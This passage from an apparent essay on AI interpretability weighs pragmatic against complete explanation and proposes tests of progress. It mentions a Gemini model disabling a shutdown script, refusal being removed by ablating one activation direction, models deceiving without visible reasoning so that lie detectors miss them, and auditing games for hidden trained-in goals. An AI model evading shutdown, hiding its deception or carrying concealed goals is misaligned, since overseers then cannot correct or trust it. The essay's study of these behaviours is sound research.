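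*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that if researchers compare every method with simple alternatives on a practical task, they will keep the methods that score well, whether or not those methods help anyone understand the model. The essay faults natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be false. This is too harsh a judgement of their usefulness, since they helped Anthropic's researchers find the faulty training data behind Claude's Russian answers. But it is a reasonable warning against mistaking a useful description for an explanation.

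The choice between the two programmes is less stark because they can share some tests. DeepMind's team accepts that complete explanation might work with more time, and asks only that its supporters show progress through results on tasks rather than through lower reconstruction error.

### Tests that would show progress

The simplest test of an explanation is to make a prediction that could turn out wrong. If researchers think Gemini disables a shutdown script out of confusion, they can predict which small change to the prompt will stop it from doing so. If they think a model refuses harmful requests because of a single direction in its activations, they can predict that removing this direction will make it comply, as DeepMind researchers found. The prediction should be about the model's behaviour. Showing that a feature labelled "being tested" becomes active during tests is weaker evidence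 than showing that changing the feature alters what the model does.

The test should also include inputs that differ from those used to form the explanation. A lie detector might learn to recognise reasoning such as "I should lie now" and score perfectly on examples that contain it, but miss a model that deceives people without writing such reasoning.

In auditing games, investigators look for a goal that someone has trained into a model, so the correct answer is known. In an early game, the investigators also had a dataset containing some of the suspicious documents used to train the goal, so a good search program could solve much of the task without any understanding of the network. Anthropic avoided this in a later game with Claude Haiku 3.5 by hiding the training data. Shone and Dunlap report that comparing a model's neurons before and after further training helps an auditor find behaviours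 planted during that training. The comparison requires a copy of the model from before the fault appeared, which an outside investigator may not have.

A stricter test, based on ARC's aim, would be to estimate from a small model's structure how often it shows a rare behaviour, and then run the model to check. If the behaviour occurs about once in 10,000 inputs, a million inputs should produce about 100 cases. If such estimates were accurate for many behaviours and models, researchers would have some reason to trust them for failures too rare to observe.
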